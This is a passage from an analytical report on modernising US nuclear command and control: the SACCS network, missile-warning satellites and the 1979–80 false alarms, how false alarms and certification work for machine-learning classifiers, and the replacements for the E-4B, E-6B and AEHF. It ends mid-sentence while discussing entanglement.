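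With internet protocols, a computer divides a message into packets and labels each with its destination address. Devices called routers read the address and forward the packet along any open path. Any machine on the network can try to contact any other, unless engineers have blocked it. An attacker who takes over one badly protected machine can therefore search from it for a way into the rest, using tools and experience from attacks on civilian networks.

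An internet-protocol network can operate without a connection to the public internet. The Air Force plans to run the new SACCS over its own networks and those of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides communications for the whole military. Encryption and strict limits on which machines can connect to one another would keep out many intruders. But these networks serve many other users, so an attack could begin in far more places.

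In exchange, the Air Force gets equipment that it can buy commercially and replace when it fails. Routers can send messages around a broken link without anyone setting up a new circuit. The Air Force also expects better terminals, lower annual costs and a connection to Sentinel, its next land-based missile. These are large advantages over the current network, which depends on soldered repairs and a shrinking stock of spares.

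The new network will also need people to defend it. The Air Force plans to set up a centre to monitor the network and its security, and HigherGov's summary of the previous year's request also mentions "Cybersecurity Operations Cells". Rossi, though he praised the old system, told Oakes it was "dangerous to assume" that his squadron could run commercial equipment in the same way as the existing equipment. The squadron would need different skills and the right number of staff for the work.

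GAO, however, wrote in a 2019 report on the government's legacy computers that they can become "more exposed to cybersecurity risks" as they age. The main reason, according to its 2016 survey, is that manufacturers eventually stop repairing security flaws. All 12 agencies it examined were using operating systems or components that had lost this support. The Pentagon was one of five using Microsoft operating systems that had been unsupported for more than a decade.

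That is a serious danger for an old Windows computer on an office network, because attackers know its flaws well, but less so for a Series/1 they cannot reach. SACCS is not completely isolated, though, because the Air Force keeps adding newer technology to it. It has solid-state storage and modernised encryption equipment, and it receives new code from a programming laboratory. Rossi also acknowledged recent changes to improve "speed or connectivity", without specifying them. Someone who could not break into the Series/1 remotely might tamper with a storage device before delivery, or with software before a technician installed it. A computer from the 1970s would probably be poor at detecting either.

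Rossi's remark therefore holds for remote attacks over an ordinary network, but it does not show that SACCS is "unhackable", as The Washington Times (2019) called it when repeating the story. The protection comes more from isolation than from age. An old machine loses most of that protection once it is connected to a modern network. The Air Force could build a closed network from new parts, though it would lose some of the savings and connections it wants from internet protocols.

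### Renewal without machine learning

The disks dated from the 1970s and had become difficult to support, and the Air Force replaced them without using machine learning. A storage device has to return exactly the data stored on it. SACCS as a whole must similarly deliver orders unaltered to the right recipients, which ordinary rule-based programs can do. The Air Force's stated aims for the full replacement are reliability, security, easier use and lower cost, and do not include machine learning.

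SACCS supports the first step of the six-step argument, that parts and skills run out, but not the last. The AI message routing that Saltini and colleagues propose may make sense for the thin line, which has to survive a nuclear attack, but SACCS does not have to. Machine learning is more likely to be useful in the planned security centre, where it might help staff spot intruders. The need for it there would come largely from the new network's use of internet protocols, more than from the old network's age.

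## Missile warning: from 1970s satellites to machine-sorted data

The missile-warning system brings sensor reports to the people who decide whether to send orders to the nuclear forces over SACCS. The case for machine learning in NC3 is strongest in missile warning, but the age of the equipment has little to do with it. According to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites in September 2026. Satellites of this type had watched for missile launches since 1970. Better software is needed because of the satellites now replacing the older types, and because of missiles that are harder to see.

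### From a few large satellites to hundreds of small ones

Each DSP satellite sat in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where it matched the earth's rotation and could watch one region continuously for the heat of rocket motors. The programme dated from the 1970s, but many of its satellites were launched later. The last of the 23 went up in 2007 and failed the next year. Besides watching for Soviet missiles, DSP detected forest fires, volcanic eruptions and, during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles.

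The Pentagon developed the next generation, the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), in the 1990s. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) lists ten SBIRS satellites and sensors carried on other satellites. Some follow highly elliptical orbits that keep them over the polar regions for long periods.

The planned successor to SBIRS, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is close to a like-for-like replacement, with more sensitive sensors in a similar arrangement. In 2021 GAO described a first phase of five satellites, but MeriTalk later gave the number as four, two in geosynchronous and two in polar orbit. The Space Force planned to launch the first late in fiscal 2025, but technical problems and a queue for rockets delayed it to March 2026 at the earliest, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). On 1 October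 2026 Albon wrote that the service was still preparing to start fielding its next warning architecture.

The main redesign is in lower orbits. The Space Development Agency (SDA), which the Pentagon set up in 2019, is building a network of small satellites that it launches in batches called tranches. Some carry infrared sensors, and the rest relay data by laser and radio. A satellite in low orbit has only a small part of the earth in view, and any one place stays in view for only about ten minutes, so continuous coverage takes many satellites. But each one is cheaper, and losing one matters less. The Space Force is also adding a smaller group in medium orbit.

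| Satellites | First launch | Orbit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | 1970 | Geosynchronous | 23, the last two retired in September 2026 |
| SBIRS | 2011 | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, including sensors on other satellites |
| Next-Gen OPIR | Planned for 2026 | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 planned |
| SDA network, sensors and relays | 2025, after a trial batch in 2023 | Low | 616 planned in the first three operational tranches |
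| Medium-orbit satellites | Planned for 2026 | Medium | 24 to 36 planned |

The low-orbit network is also late. SDA planned to launch the first operational satellites in September 2024 but launched them a year later, before it had finished testing the ground system. In July, Novelly (2026) reported in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms* that launches had resumed after a pause and that Congress might dissolve the agency into the Space Force. Another 21 relay satellites were launched on 10 October, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*.

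The sensor satellites matter most for warning. The Space Development Agency's *Tracking Layer Fact Sheet* (2024) promised global coverage from the 82 low-orbit sensor satellites in the first two operational tranches, together with the medium-orbit group. The agency has since ordered 72 more for the third tranche, for a total of about $3.5 billion, and plans to start launching them in 2029. GAO found that the network needs all three tranches to reach its full capability.

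The Pentagon has committed nearly $11 billion to the low-orbit network since 2020 and plans to have spent nearly $35 billion by the end of fiscal 2029, including relays. For comparison, the Space Force's entire budget request for fiscal 2027 is $71 billion, according to SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Seeks $71 Billion FY2027 Budget* (2026). Spending will continue after 2029 because each satellite lasts only about five years. GAO found that the Pentagon had no reliable estimate of what it would cost to keep the network going.

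The new satellites also need new ground software, so the Space Force is building FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) to operate Next-Gen OPIR and process its data. By May 2024 the service had received a first FORGE product, but the software for controlling the satellites was behind schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *Next Gen OPIR 2 steps forward 1 step back* (2024). The service planned to start with an interim control system from Lockheed Martin, the company building the satellites.

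The ground radars have had no such succession, only periodic upgrades at their Cold War sites.

### How the reports come together

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), two senators' report on their investigation of a run of false alarms, is still the fullest public account of how a network like Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) fits together. It describes the path of the data from sensor to commander.

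In a Soviet attack, the satellites would have detected the missiles first, shortly after launch. The coastal PAVE PAWS radars would have detected submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would have picked up land-based missiles several minutes after that. The PARCS radar in North Dakota would have tracked the land-based missiles near the end of their flight.

Most sensors sent their data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed the results to commanders. The satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent their data directly to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate. Duty officers at those posts could therefore check NORAD's report of a submarine-missile attack against data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

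Any sign of a launch, or even ambiguous data, led to a "missile display conference" among the duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 display conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, of which 3,703 were routine and 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

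Most of the routine cases arose because the satellites had to be sensitive. Sunlight, weather and fires can all look something like a rocket motor, and a detector that ignored every doubtful signal might miss a real launch.

Computers have helped sort warning data since SAGE in the 1950s. NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, opened in 1966 with its own data-processing system, and planning for a replacement, called 427M, began almost at once. By 1981, the 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). One group of machines handled messages, another processed warnings, and a third tracked more than 4,000 objects in space. The warning process also compared each infrared signal with recorded signals from earlier Soviet launches. Missile warning has therefore long involved matching new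 readings against past examples, and machine learning would extend this by letting software work out from the examples which features to compare.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a mass Soviet attack. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning system, an incident usually known as the training-tape error. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the alarm was so convincing because the displays showed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and nothing suggested a local fault.

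Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. About six minutes into the alarm, satellite data did not confirm an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The false data had entered the system downstream of the sensors, so exposing the error meant checking the sensors directly.

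The next false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, then more eighteen seconds later. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines, because they might not escape if they waited for confirmation. Strategic Air Command's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display began to show submarine-launched ones.

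Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. They gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different data. Even so, the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

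During one of these two alarms, a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and woke him with news of a huge attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980 and says the aide reported 2,200 missiles. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

NORAD then tried to find the fault by running the system exactly as it had on 3 June. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and false warnings again went out to the other command posts. Some bomber crews started their engines. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), noted that this time staff had contained the alarm before it reached a threat assessment conference. GAO lists such a conference on 6 June, but the memo and the senators'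 count both suggest that GAO was wrong.

The cause was one faulty integrated circuit in a device that put NORAD's results into messages. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents. To check its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of those zeros to twos.

The repairs covered software and procedures as well as the chip. NORAD built a $16 million copy of the system in Colorado Springs so that nobody would have to test software on the live one. Programmers added checks that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and NORAD's staff got their first display of what they were sending. The messages used to check the lines got a new format that nobody could mistake for an attack. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions,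 they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Old equipment does not appear to have caused the false alarms, although the National Security Archive refers to "worn out computer chips". During the investigation, four laboratories and companies examined tarnish on the chip's pins, and all concluded that it had not caused the fault. The system had come into use only in 1979, although its designers had conceived it in 1968. GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and too few software checks. It also found that the new system's computers, which were standard military models NORAD had to use, were unsuited to the job because they could not easily handle data as it arrived.

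NORAD had hoped to finish replacing 427M in 1988, but the work took far longer. GAO's *Attack Warning* (July 1989) found that after almost eight years no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation. Two years later GAO reported that the full cost would be at least $360 million more than Congress had been told. The warning computers' "last major upgrade in the 1980s" was therefore still unfinished when the decade ended.

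### New targets and more data

A traditional ballistic missile is fairly easy to follow. Its motor burns brightly, and once the motor stops, gravity largely determines its path, so a computer can use equations to predict where it will land. Hypersonic weapons, which Russia and China have both demonstrated, are harder to follow because they can manoeuvre in flight and are dimmer after launch, when a sensor has to detect heat from air friction instead of a rocket flame.

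The new satellites are better placed to detect such targets, but their low orbit makes the background harder to filter out. A geosynchronous satellite views a nearly still background, against which a moving bright spot stands out. A satellite in low orbit circles the earth in about 90 minutes, so clouds, coastlines and reflections sweep across its view. Software has to remove this clutter without removing a faint missile.

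It must do so quickly and largely in space. GAO describes the planned sequence:

1. The infrared sensor takes a series of images.
2. A processor on the satellite suppresses the clutter and picks out possible missiles.
3. The processor joins the detections into a two-dimensional track, recording the object's position, motion and brightness.
4. Relay satellites pass the track to the ground.
5. Ground software combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional one.

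Steps 2 and 5 suit machine learning. Engineers may find it hard to write a rule for every combination of cloud, sunlight and viewing angle, but software can learn what an empty background looks like from millions of images. People also could not combine data from hundreds of moving sensors by hand in the time available. The fifth step of the argument from age, that there is too much data for people to handle, is clearly true here, but age is not the cause because the data come from the newest satellites in the system.

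Hand-written rules may still be good enough for much of this work. Programmers have decades of experience with tracking equations and image filters, and GAO describes the contractors' products only as "algorithms", which could mean either hand-written rules or machine learning. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms by combining readings from several sensors, but they present this as an assumption based on official statements, not on test results. They also think it highly likely that AI is already entering NC3, because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the government's nuclear laboratories. Those projects test language models on research tasks and security risks, which is a very different task from finding missiles in infrared images.

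The published trials of the low-orbit satellites show modest progress. SDA's first batch followed a short-range ballistic missile through its flight, but in these trials an operator had to tell the satellite in advance to record for a ten-minute window, and the raw data took days to reach the ground. The satellites were launched without their on-board processing software, and SDA first managed to load it onto one of them in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. The first operational tranche is SDA's first attempt to detect launches without an operator's advance instruction.

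Defence officials told GAO that finding targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the sensor network. SDA replied that its contractors had shown several times that their software could suppress clutter for a range of targets. GAO gives no detection or false-alarm rates for those demonstrations, so it is hard to say how close the software is to the standard nuclear warning requires.

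### What a second alarm is worth

That standard is very high because attacks are so rare. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10 million. Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000 when there is no attack.

Over 10 billion such occasions, of which 1,000 are attacks, one sensor would report 990 of the attacks but also give about a million false alarms. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both would report about 980 of the attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same occasion only about 100 times.

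| Evidence | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 990 | 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 980 | 100 | About 91% |
| Alarms from two sensors that share a classifier | 980 | 100,000 | About 1% |

Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. An attack is still very unlikely after one alarm but probable after two.

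The last row of the table assumes that the two sensors share a classifier, the software that labels each signal as a missile or something else. It also assumes that when the classifier causes a false alarm on the first sensor, it causes one on the second 1 time in 10. Each sensor alone is as accurate as before, but false double alarms are a thousand times more common. A commander who still took two alarms to mean a 91 percent chance of attack would greatly overestimate the danger.

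A better classifier would not easily make up for this. If it cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, but a false alarm from one sensor still coincided with one from the other 1 time in 10, two alarms would mean about a 9 percent chance of attack. Getting back to 91 percent would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million for each sensor. Shared software can also make both sensors miss the same attack. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 attack in 10,000, but if the second sensor missed everything the first one missed, both would miss 1 in 100.

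The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If commanders in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to about 91 percent. Independence matters most then, because people may be ready to believe the first alarm they see.

The lesson for dual phenomenology is that using two kinds of sensor is not enough if their data then pass through the same software. Hays presents the Pentagon's guidance on the practice as a response to the false alarms and adds that the term "dual phenomenology" does not appear in unclassified government documents. But Hart and Goldwater used the term in their 1980 report and said the practice had been a fundamental feature of the system "for many years", so it was already in place when the false alarms happened. The errors arose in computers that handled the results from every sensor, and officers could expose them because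 they could get sensor data by another route.

Designers could preserve that protection by giving the satellites and the radars separate classifiers, trained by different teams on different data, and by keeping direct access to the sensor readings. A single model that combines all the data might be more accurate on average, but its output would count as one piece of evidence however many sensors fed it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over evidence against it, could lead people to forget this.

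### Certifying software that learns from examples

Before the military uses a component in NC3, it has to establish that the component does exactly what it should and nothing else, a process called nuclear certification. A sensor needs a specific approval to feed the ITW/AA network, and in November 2022 Derek Tournear, then SDA's director, explained the two main tests (Breaking Defense, *Space Development Agency missile tracking data will inform NC3*, 2022).

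The sensor's error rates must be low enough for commanders to believe its warnings. Tournear was not worried about this, because several satellites, in both low and medium orbit, should detect the same launch. That would help if one satellite had a fault, but much less if a natural event looked like a missile to all of them, since they all work in the infrared. GAO also found that several contractors in the first two operational tranches use the same supplier for both sensors and clutter-suppression software. GAO saw this as an advantage because lessons from the trial satellites would carry over, but errors could carry over too.

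The other test is whether the sensor can keep working through a nuclear attack. Engineers have traditionally met it by hardening each satellite. Tournear wanted the military to judge the network as a whole, because it could lose many satellites and still give warning. That is reasonable for a network of hundreds, but it meant agreeing on a new standard first, and Tournear did not know whether SDA would have its certification by 2025 or 2026. Until certification, the military would have new data that it could not formally rely on, but Tournear saw no hurry because the geosynchronous and polar satellites would go on providing certified warning for decades.

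Learned software makes the first test harder. When a program follows written rules, an examiner can trace why a signal set off an alarm and work out how the program would treat an untried signal. A learned classifier's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that no one chose individually, so examiners have to rely much more on testing it with examples.

To be 95 percent confident that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no false alarms. They would need about 30 million for the same confidence in the rate of 1 in 10 million that a shared classifier would have to meet in the example above. Showing directly that two sensors give a joint false alarm no more than once in 100 million occasions would take some 300 million paired trials. In practice, engineers have to design the sensors to be independent, because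 they could hardly prove independence by testing.

The satellites record clouds, fires and harmless rocket launches every day, which provides plenty of real data on what is not an attack for both training and testing. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, and confirming a 99 percent detection rate would take about 300 attacks without a miss. Test flights and missiles fired in regional wars provide data on single launches, but not on hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy jams the sensors and attacks the satellites.

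Developers can make up for the lack of real attack data with simulated attacks, but then the classifier learns what its developers think an attack looks like. The data behind the false alarm of November 1979 looked genuine because people had designed them to resemble a Soviet strike. A classifier trained on similar scenarios would probably have labelled them a real attack with high confidence. It might also have missed a real attack of a kind the scenario writers had not imagined.

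The military could freeze a learned classifier's settings, then test and certify that version much as it would an ordinary program. But new missiles and new sensors call for retraining, which can change how the classifier handles signals it used to classify correctly, so examiners would have to repeat most of the tests. SDA plans a new tranche of satellites every two years, with improved technology each time. Defence officials told GAO that each contractor's sensor would need to be proven in orbit together with its own clutter software.

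## Command aircraft and protected satellites

If an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground, the president would send orders mainly through command aircraft and through communications satellites designed to work during a nuclear war. The Pentagon is replacing both, the aircraft mainly because they are old. The satellites are much newer, and the case for replacing them rests more on weapons that could reach them.

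### What the aircraft do

The Air Force's four E-4Bs are flying command centres from which the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could direct nuclear and conventional forces. The type first flew in June 1973, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*.

The Navy's 16 E-6Bs do two jobs. For TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"), they relay orders to ballistic missile submarines. For Looking Glass, they serve as airborne command posts for bombers and land-based missiles, and can launch the missiles by radio as a backup. The E-4B could not take over everything the E-6B does, because it cannot launch missiles (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed*).

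Reaching submerged submarines takes very-low-frequency radio, which needs a very long antenna. A signal at 20 kilohertz has a wavelength of 15 kilometres, and a simple wire antenna works best at about half a wavelength, or 7.5 kilometres (4.7 miles). The E-6B therefore trails a wire about five miles long and flies in tight circles so that much of it hangs down. The E-4B has a 15,000-foot wire for the same purpose, according to *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* (Cenciotti, 2026). Such low frequencies carry very little data, but enough for a short message such as a launch order.

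### Keeping old airliners in the air

Boeing closed the 707 production line in 1991, soon after building the E-6Bs, and stopped making the E-4B's model of 747 at about the same time. Airlines have since retired nearly all their planes of both types, so the military can no longer rely on a civilian market for parts and mechanics.

Small fleets make this worse. The Air Force keeps one of its four E-4Bs on alert at all times, and each overhaul puts a quarter of the fleet out of service. The Navy has had to use operational E-6Bs to train pilots. It tried to convert a second-hand British radar aircraft, also based on the 707, into a trainer, but gave up in 2025 and now uses a contractor's Boeing 737.

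The electronics are often much newer than the airframes. Bennet (2026), in *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B*, reports a contract worth up to $984 million for further work on the E-4B's communications. The contract runs until June 2037, almost a year after the Air Force is due to have replaced the aircraft. Some overlap is prudent, since the successor may be late, but it means the Air Force pays for a life extension and a replacement at once.

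### The E-4C: a newer 747

In April 2024 the Air Force chose Sierra Nevada Corporation to build the E-4B's successor, the E-4C, under a $13 billion contract that runs to July 2036. *Sierra Nevada gears up to build US Air Force 'doomsday' planes* (Losey, 2024) reports that the company is converting five Boeing 747-8 airliners from Korean Air, the oldest delivered in 2015. Sierra Nevada will add antennas, computers and wiring, while Lockheed Martin hardens the aircraft against radiation and electromagnetic pulse. Sierra Nevada, which beat Boeing to the contract, had previously worked on smaller aircraft (Aviation Week, 2024).

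This is close to a like-for-like replacement, and some of the old problem may return. Boeing delivered its last 747 in January 2023, so the E-4C will also enter service on an airframe that is no longer made. Parts should be easier to find at first, because many 747-8 freighters are still flying, but second-hand aircraft come with existing wear. In January 2026 a DC Newsroom blog post, *Stringer cracks found in replacement E-4C Doomsday Planes* (2026), reported a $26.3 million contract change for structural repairs to one of the future E-4Cs, a small sum beside the programme's $13 billion. Stringers are the lengthwise strips that stiffen an aircraft's skin.

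Flight testing of the E-4C began in September 2025. The Air Force requested $2.2 billion for the aircraft in fiscal 2027 and plans to spend more than $10 billion on its development over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*. The critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design, runs from fiscal 2027 through fiscal 2029. That leaves under seven years to finish, test and deliver the fleet. The fleet may grow, since Flying's *U.S. Air Force May Expand E-4C Order* describes plans to base six to eight E-4Cs in Nebraska.

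### The E-130J: a smaller aircraft for one job

For submarine communications, the Navy chose the C-130J-30, a four-engined propeller transport still in production. In December 2024 the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, announced that Northrop Grumman would lead the work under a $3.5 billion contract. D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Navy Receives First C-130J-30 for TACAMO Program* that the Navy accepted the first aircraft on 15 October 2026. It is still essentially a transport because Northrop Grumman has yet to install the mission equipment, including very-low-frequency radio systems from Collins Aerospace.

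Fitting that equipment into a smaller aircraft has proved difficult. An independent review warned in September 2024 that the contractors would have to make existing systems lighter for the C-130. The Navy went ahead, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the contractors were now doing this. The decision to begin production has slipped by about a year, to April 2029. GAO also warned in 2025 that the aircraft might not be available for duty as often as the Navy requires.

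The Navy plans to buy 31 aircraft, including six for development, according to TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. The programme would cost about $22.7 billion, or $732.8 million per aircraft with development included. The 25 production aircraft account for $9 billion of that, at $360.9 million each. Most of the money therefore goes on developing a nuclear relay aircraft, even though the Navy is starting from an existing transport.

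Operational testing of the new aircraft will not begin before June 2033. The Navy's upgrades should keep the E-6B flying until fiscal 2038, which leaves about five years for testing and the changeover, or less if there are further delays.

GAO also criticised how the Navy is developing the E-130J. GAO wanted the Navy to start with a "minimum viable product", a first version that does the essential job and that engineers then improve. Navy officials replied that they had fixed detailed requirements before development began and could not deliver an aircraft that fell short of them. The programme office later told GAO that it was developing a minimum viable product, but gave no documents to support this.

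The officials' original answer is partly persuasive. An aircraft that only usually gets a launch order through would not provide positive control, and the E-6B can cover the mission in the meantime. But some requirements matter less than others for relaying an order, and GAO's approach might show which ones the Navy could postpone to save weight.

### Why two jobs now need two aircraft

According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the Air Force flew the Looking Glass mission on EC-135s until it moved to the Navy's E-6B in 1998. Sharing one aircraft between the Air Force and Navy missions made sense because nuclear forces were smaller and the E-6B was large enough to carry both sets of equipment.

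The Pentagon later considered combining the missions further. Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force Looking into Acquisition Strategy* described the planned successor to the E-4B as a replacement for the E-6B too. The Navy instead pursued its own aircraft, and TWZ's *Navy Drops Air Force’s Mission From Its Next ‘Doomsday Plane’* reported that this aircraft would not serve the bombers and land-based missiles even in the long term. A comment in Breaking Defense said that "the services' interests have since diverged."

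The C-130 suits the submarine mission. It can use runways too short for a 707, so the Navy could spread its aircraft among many airfields, making it hard for an enemy to destroy them all on the ground. It flies lower and more slowly than a 707, but very-low-frequency signals follow the curve of the earth, so altitude matters little for reaching submarines.

Launching a Minuteman from the air requires a roughly straight radio path from the aircraft to the silo. At 40,000 feet, a typical height for a jet, the radio horizon is about 245 nautical miles away. At 28,000 feet, nearer a propeller aircraft's height, it is about 205 nautical miles away, so the signal covers about 30 percent less area. Looking Glass also needs seats and consoles for its staff, on an airframe that already has little capacity for extra weight.

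The Air Force is therefore taking the mission back under a programme called Looking Glass-Next. It announced the first meeting with industry on 9 December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Take Back on Looking Glass Mission for Nuclear C3*. SamSearch's *Air Force Hosts Classified Industry Day for Looking Glass-Next Acquisition Strategies* lists a classified meeting for June 2026. The Air Force could buy a separate aircraft or add the equipment to the E-4C. Using the E-4C would avoid the need for a separate fleet, but it would put the national command post and the backup system for launching missiles on the same few aircraft. Congress also told the Air Force to consider the C-130J, and restricted some of its funds until it reported on its plans.

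The Air Force expected to settle its acquisition strategy by the end of September 2026. In August TWZ still described the programme as in its very early stages, with the number of aircraft undecided. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, said he had "full confidence" that the military could sustain the existing aircraft until their replacements arrive.

| Successor | Takes over from | Airframe | Planned number | Next steps |
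|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4C | E-4B | Used Boeing 747-8 | 5, perhaps rising to 8 | Design review in fiscal 2027 to 2029; contract ends July 2036 |
| E-130J | E-6B, for submarines | New C-130J-30 | 31, including 6 for development | Production decision in April 2029; operational testing from June 2033 |
| Looking Glass-Next | E-6B, for missiles and bombers | Undecided | Undecided | Budget to rise from $65 million in fiscal 2027 to $409.5 million in 2028 |

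Splitting the missions restores the arrangement of the early 1980s, when the Navy flew the submarine relay and the Air Force ran the airborne command posts.

### A satellite link for nuclear war

The six Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites carry protected messages for nuclear and conventional forces from geosynchronous orbit. The last was launched in 2020.

AEHF satellites are protected mainly by the frequency they use. The disturbed atmosphere after a nuclear explosion absorbs radio signals, but absorption falls roughly with the square of the frequency. AEHF terminals transmit to the satellites at about 44 gigahertz, some 150 times the 300 megahertz of older military satellite radios, so absorption of their signals is about 20,000 times lower.

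High frequencies also help against jamming. The signal hops around a band 2 gigahertz wide in a secret sequence. If it occupies 20 kilohertz at any moment, an enemy who cannot predict the next hop has to spread the jamming over 100,000 times as much spectrum, and so needs far more power to have the same effect. High-frequency antennas also form narrow beams, and a jammer outside the beam does little harm.

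The satellites can pass messages directly to one another, so an order from an aircraft over Nebraska can reach a ship in the Pacific without passing through a ground station abroad, which an enemy might destroy.

The terminals that use these satellites are therefore hard to build. A terminal on a bomber has to keep a narrow beam on a distant satellite while the aircraft turns, change frequency in exact time with the satellite, and survive an electromagnetic pulse. The Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), the programme to build such terminals for command posts and aircraft, fell far behind the satellite programme.

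The Air Force hired Boeing for FAB-T in 2002, grew unhappy with the company's performance and gave the work to Raytheon in June 2014, according to Defense Daily. By then the first AEHF satellite had been in orbit for almost four years. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, testified in February 2024 that the command-post terminals, which include those for the E-4B and E-6B, were nearly all in place. The first AEHF satellite reached the end of its 14-year design life six months later.

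The delay has been longer for the bombers. GAO found that the Pentagon had put off developing key satellite terminals for them by several years, according to *GAO*, an undated news item in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congress provided about $210 million for the terminals in fiscal 2025, and the Air Force then moved the programme into its budget for buying aircraft. The terminals are to go on the B-52 bomber and the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft.

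The satellites were in use throughout this time because they also work with terminals built for Milstar, their predecessor. But those terminals could not use the higher data rates for which the Air Force had bought the new satellites. GAO has found a similar weakness in the Air Force's management of NC3 generally. Defense Daily's *Air Force’s Nuclear Command, Control and Communications Face Challenges, GAO Says* reported that the service had concentrated on short-term problems in keeping current systems running.

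### Weapons that reach high orbits

The satellites will wear out, so their age determines roughly when the Space Force needs new ones. Age is little help in designing the replacements, for which planners have to consider how an enemy would attack them.

A missile fired from the ground takes about five hours to reach geosynchronous orbit by the path that uses the least fuel. That gives the satellite's operators time to notice it and perhaps to move the satellite. A spacecraft already in the same orbit could give much less warning. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of geosynchronous orbit. Removing debris is a legitimate use of such a craft, but in principle it could also tow away someone else's working satellite.

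An enemy could interrupt the satellite's service without touching it, through jamming or a cyberattack on the ground stations. Because the attacker could stop either one later, these methods might be more tempting early in a war than a physical attack.

A network of small satellites in low orbit, like the one for missile warning, could better withstand attacks on individual satellites, but a nuclear explosion in low orbit would damage many satellites there at once. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit are far enough away to escape most of the effects. The Congressional Research Service notes US concern about a Russian nuclear weapon in space, and Hays writes that Russia may place one in low orbit.

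The planned successor to AEHF, Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS), will also operate mainly in geosynchronous orbit. In July 2025 Boeing announced a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites, with options for two more. The Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for the programme in fiscal 2026. The Space Force wants better protection against cyberattack and jamming, and coverage of the Arctic, which satellites above the equator reach poorly.

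The largest change is that ESS is for nuclear forces, whereas AEHF serves the whole military. Separate programmes called Protected Tactical SATCOM will serve conventional forces. The new ESS satellites will still be few, expensive and easy to find, but an enemy will have less reason to attack them in a conventional war.

### The dispute over shared satellites

Analysts call the shared use of equipment for nuclear and conventional war "entanglement". In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the best-known case that it is dangerous. His main example was missile-warning satellites, but the argument also applies to AEHF.

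Suppose that China and the United States are fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific. China disables an AEHF satellite because American ships depend on it. The same satellite would carry orders to American nuclear forces. Acton described three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war, even if neither side wanted one:

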